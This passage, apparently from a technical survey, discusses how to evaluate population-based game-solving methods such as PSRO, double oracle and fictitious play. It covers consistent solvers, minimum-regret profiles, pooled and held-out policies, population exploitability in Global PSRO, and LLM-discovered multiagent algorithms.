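Researchers have often evaluated each method with its own solver. In round 2, this makes fictitious play look better than double oracle, with a regret of 1.50 against 2, although the two populations are identical. In round 3, fictitious play's regret falls although its population has gained no new strategies. In round 4, its regret is still 1.03, although its population now contains the equilibrium. When both methods are scored by the equilibrium of their empirical games, they tie in round 2 and double oracle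 leads in round 3.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating every population with the same solver, whichever solver each method used in training. They call this the consistency criterion. Scoring each method with its own solver was also misleading in larger games. In an artificial game with 100 strategies per player, it put fictitious play ahead for about thirty rounds, but Wang and colleagues show that this lead did not reflect better exploration.

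Using one solver throughout doesn't guarantee a good comparison. In Leduc poker, a simplified version of poker, the regret of double oracle's equal-weight mixture rose during much of the run, which made it look as if adding strategies made the population worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the new strategies were good at exploiting the current equilibrium but otherwise poor at poker. These strategies helped the population by ruling out weak solutions, but giving them equal weight produced a bad mixture.

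### The mixture that represents a population

The evaluator can use a population's best mixture to avoid penalising the population for a badly chosen one. Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman defined the minimum-regret constrained profile as the profile with the lowest regret in the full game among those that use only strategies in the population. In the three-strategy example, a player limited to strategies 1 and 3 minimises regret by playing strategy 1 about 41% of the time. The regret is then 1.22, compared with 1.50 for the equal-weight mixture and 2 for the equilibrium of the two-strategy game.

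This lowest regret cannot rise when a population grows, because the old mixtures remain available. It reaches zero exactly when the population contains an equilibrium of the full game. It is hard to compute because the search has to try many mixtures, and measuring the regret of each one requires a best response from the full game, which may take a whole training run.

Wang and colleagues reduce the work with an upper bound. If σ_j is the probability of the opponent's strategy j, then

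max_s Σ_j σ_j u(s, j) ≤ Σ_j σ_j max_s u(s, j)

The right-hand side lets the deviating player choose a separate best response to each strategy, as if it knew which one the opponent had drawn. The evaluator then needs only one best response per strategy and can reuse these responses for every mixture. In 30 small empirical games drawn from a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1,000 and 1,000, the lowest regret found averaged 222, summed over the two players. The approximation averaged 314 and the equilibrium of the empirical game averaged 470, so the equilibrium often represented its population poorly.

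In larger games, they propose trying several solvers on all the populations and evaluating with the one that gives the lowest total regret:

M* = argmin_M Σ_r Σ_t regret(M(X_rt))

where X_rt is the population of run r after round t, M(X_rt) is the mixture that solver M chooses from it, and regret is measured in the full game. The evaluator can also choose a different solver for each round, as long as it is the same for every method.

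A comparison of double oracle and PRD in Leduc poker shows how much this can matter:

| How the populations were scored | Apparent result |
|---|---|
| Each with its own solver | PRD far ahead |
| Both by equilibrium | Little difference |
| Both by PRD | PRD slightly ahead in later rounds |

In both methods' populations, PRD found mixtures with lower regret than the equilibrium. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the last comparison the most reliable. PRD explored slightly better, but most of its apparent lead came from choosing a better mixture. A developer who only wants the final mixture can still compare the methods using each one's own solver, since that solver produces the mixture the developer would get.

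### Held-out policies and pooled populations

All these measures require a best response in the full game. When nobody can compute one, evaluators often look for profitable deviations among policies they already have.

Smith and colleagues tested two variants of PSRO that need less training. They measured regret against each run's own policies plus a fixed set of held-out policies taken from the solutions of separate PSRO runs. The held-out set had six policies in most games and nine in a three-player game. In a game where two players compete to harvest apples that grow back slowly, one variant found a solution with about 30% less regret than ordinary PSRO, using a quarter as many training simulations.

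The held-out policies prevent a run from looking good just because its own population contains no strong opponents. But the full set of possible deviations still differs between runs, so finding a strong policy makes a run's own test harder. Six policies may also miss the most profitable deviation, especially if they all came from similar training runs.

Another approach is to pool the policies from every run and measure every solution against the whole pool. All the methods then face the same deviations, but the measured regret is still a lower bound, and it may be closer to the true regret for some methods than for others. Suppose method A's solution has a true regret of 0.3 and method B's has 0.2. If the pool contains the best deviation from B's solution but no deviation from A's that gains more than 0.1, method A will look better.

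Wang and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in a poker game small enough to compute exact best responses. Fictitious play had higher regret than its competitor in the full game but lower regret against the pooled policies. They think this can happen when one method finds strategies that exploit the other's solutions but not vice versa. Pooling more runs of the same methods might not help, because they could all miss the same deviation. Training a new best response against each final solution would be a better check, just as new adversaries exposed weaknesses in Go programs that had resisted earlier adversaries.

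### Population exploitability

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, measure a population by the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve:

PE(Π) = min over mixtures σ of Π of exploitability(σ)

This population exploitability is the regret of the minimum-regret profile, averaged over the players instead of summed. For a population with only rock and paper, the best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper. An opponent who always plays scissors, or always plays paper, beats this mixture by an average of 1/3 of a point, so the population exploitability is 1/3. Always playing paper is the equilibrium when both players are limited to rock and paper, but it loses a full point to scissors.

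In two-player zero-sum games, finding the best mixture means minimising an opponent's largest possible gain. If the full payoff table is available, this is a straightforward optimisation problem. In larger games, Zhang and colleagues approximate the answer with two learners. One adjusts the mixture by regret minimisation, a family of methods that includes the regret matching RPOSST used in Gran Turismo. The other is a neural network that keeps training to beat the current mixture. The network's final payoff is the estimate. It will be too low if the network has not learned the best response, and too high if the mixture is not yet the best one.

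The paper's algorithm, Global PSRO, also uses this estimate to decide which policies to add. In each round it trains responses to several mixtures, one chosen by an ordinary solver and the rest at random. It estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each response, and keeps the response with the best score. The score includes a penalty for low weight in the mixture, because an estimate can be low by accident even when the new policy has hardly any weight. Global PSRO also adds the policy that the evaluation trained to beat the enlarged population.

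Zhang and colleagues prove that for any solver limited to the current payoff table, there is a zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either never finds an equilibrium or finds one only after adding every strategy. The proof constructs the game by following the solver's choices, making each new strategy the best response to the solver's latest mixture and having it beat all the strategies already included. The last strategy PSRO can add beats all the others, so it is the equilibrium. In a game of this kind, a solver with access to the full payoff table could find the equilibrium after adding only three strategies.

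Each method was given the same number of training steps, including those Global PSRO spends on evaluating candidates. The table shows estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding card game, because calculating it exactly would have taken too much computation. NeuPL is a version of PSRO in which one neural network represents the whole population.

| Method | After 19 million steps | After 115 million | After 154 million |
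|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL with α-Rank | 0.244 | 0.187 | 0.132 |
| PSRO with α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.162 | 0.178 |
| PSRO with equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.206 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.230 |

Global PSRO finished well ahead, although NeuPL with α-Rank led at first. The order of the ordinary PSRO versions is less certain. The estimated population exploitability for equal weights rose from 0.200 to 0.254 between 115 and 134 million steps, then fell to 0.230. True population exploitability cannot rise as a population grows, so the rise must be an estimation error, and it is larger than the final gap between equal weights and equilibrium. Global PSRO's final lead of 0.086 over the next method in the table is larger than any such rise. In Kuhn poker, where a few policies cover most of the game, PSRO with an equilibrium solver did as well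 as Global PSRO or slightly better.

Population exploitability is harder to compute outside two-player zero-sum games, and Zhang and colleagues leave other games to future work. Their method therefore does not directly apply to negotiations like those Li and Wellman studied.

A population with low exploitability can also be a poor set of test opponents. For example, a population containing only a uniformly random rock-paper-scissors player has an exploitability of zero, but every policy gets the same average score against it. Population exploitability measures how well a population can do against its strongest opponent, while estimating population scores requires opponents against which different agents get different scores.

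### Separate mixtures for training and evaluation

The best mixture of strategies to train against may not be the best one to play. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by using separate parts of the PSRO program to choose the mixture for training and the mixture for measuring exploitability. To improve the program, a system called AlphaEvolve repeatedly prompted a language model to rewrite it and favoured versions that produced less exploitable strategies in four small games.

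The resulting algorithm used different settings for the two purposes. Li and colleagues then removed its components one at a time and tested the results on 14 other games. Their simplified version went back to one solver for both purposes, averaged over its calculation steps. On those 14 games, its exploitability was typically about 13% lower than the original's. Both versions ranked in the top three against existing solvers in all 18 games.

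These results measure the strategies that each complete algorithm produces. The language model could change both how policies are found and how they are mixed, so the results do not show how much each contributed to the improvement. Applying the same solver to every algorithm's population, as Wang and colleagues recommend, would help separate the two. Li and colleagues computed every payoff and best response exactly, so their comparison has no sampling error, but this limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 distinct decision situations.
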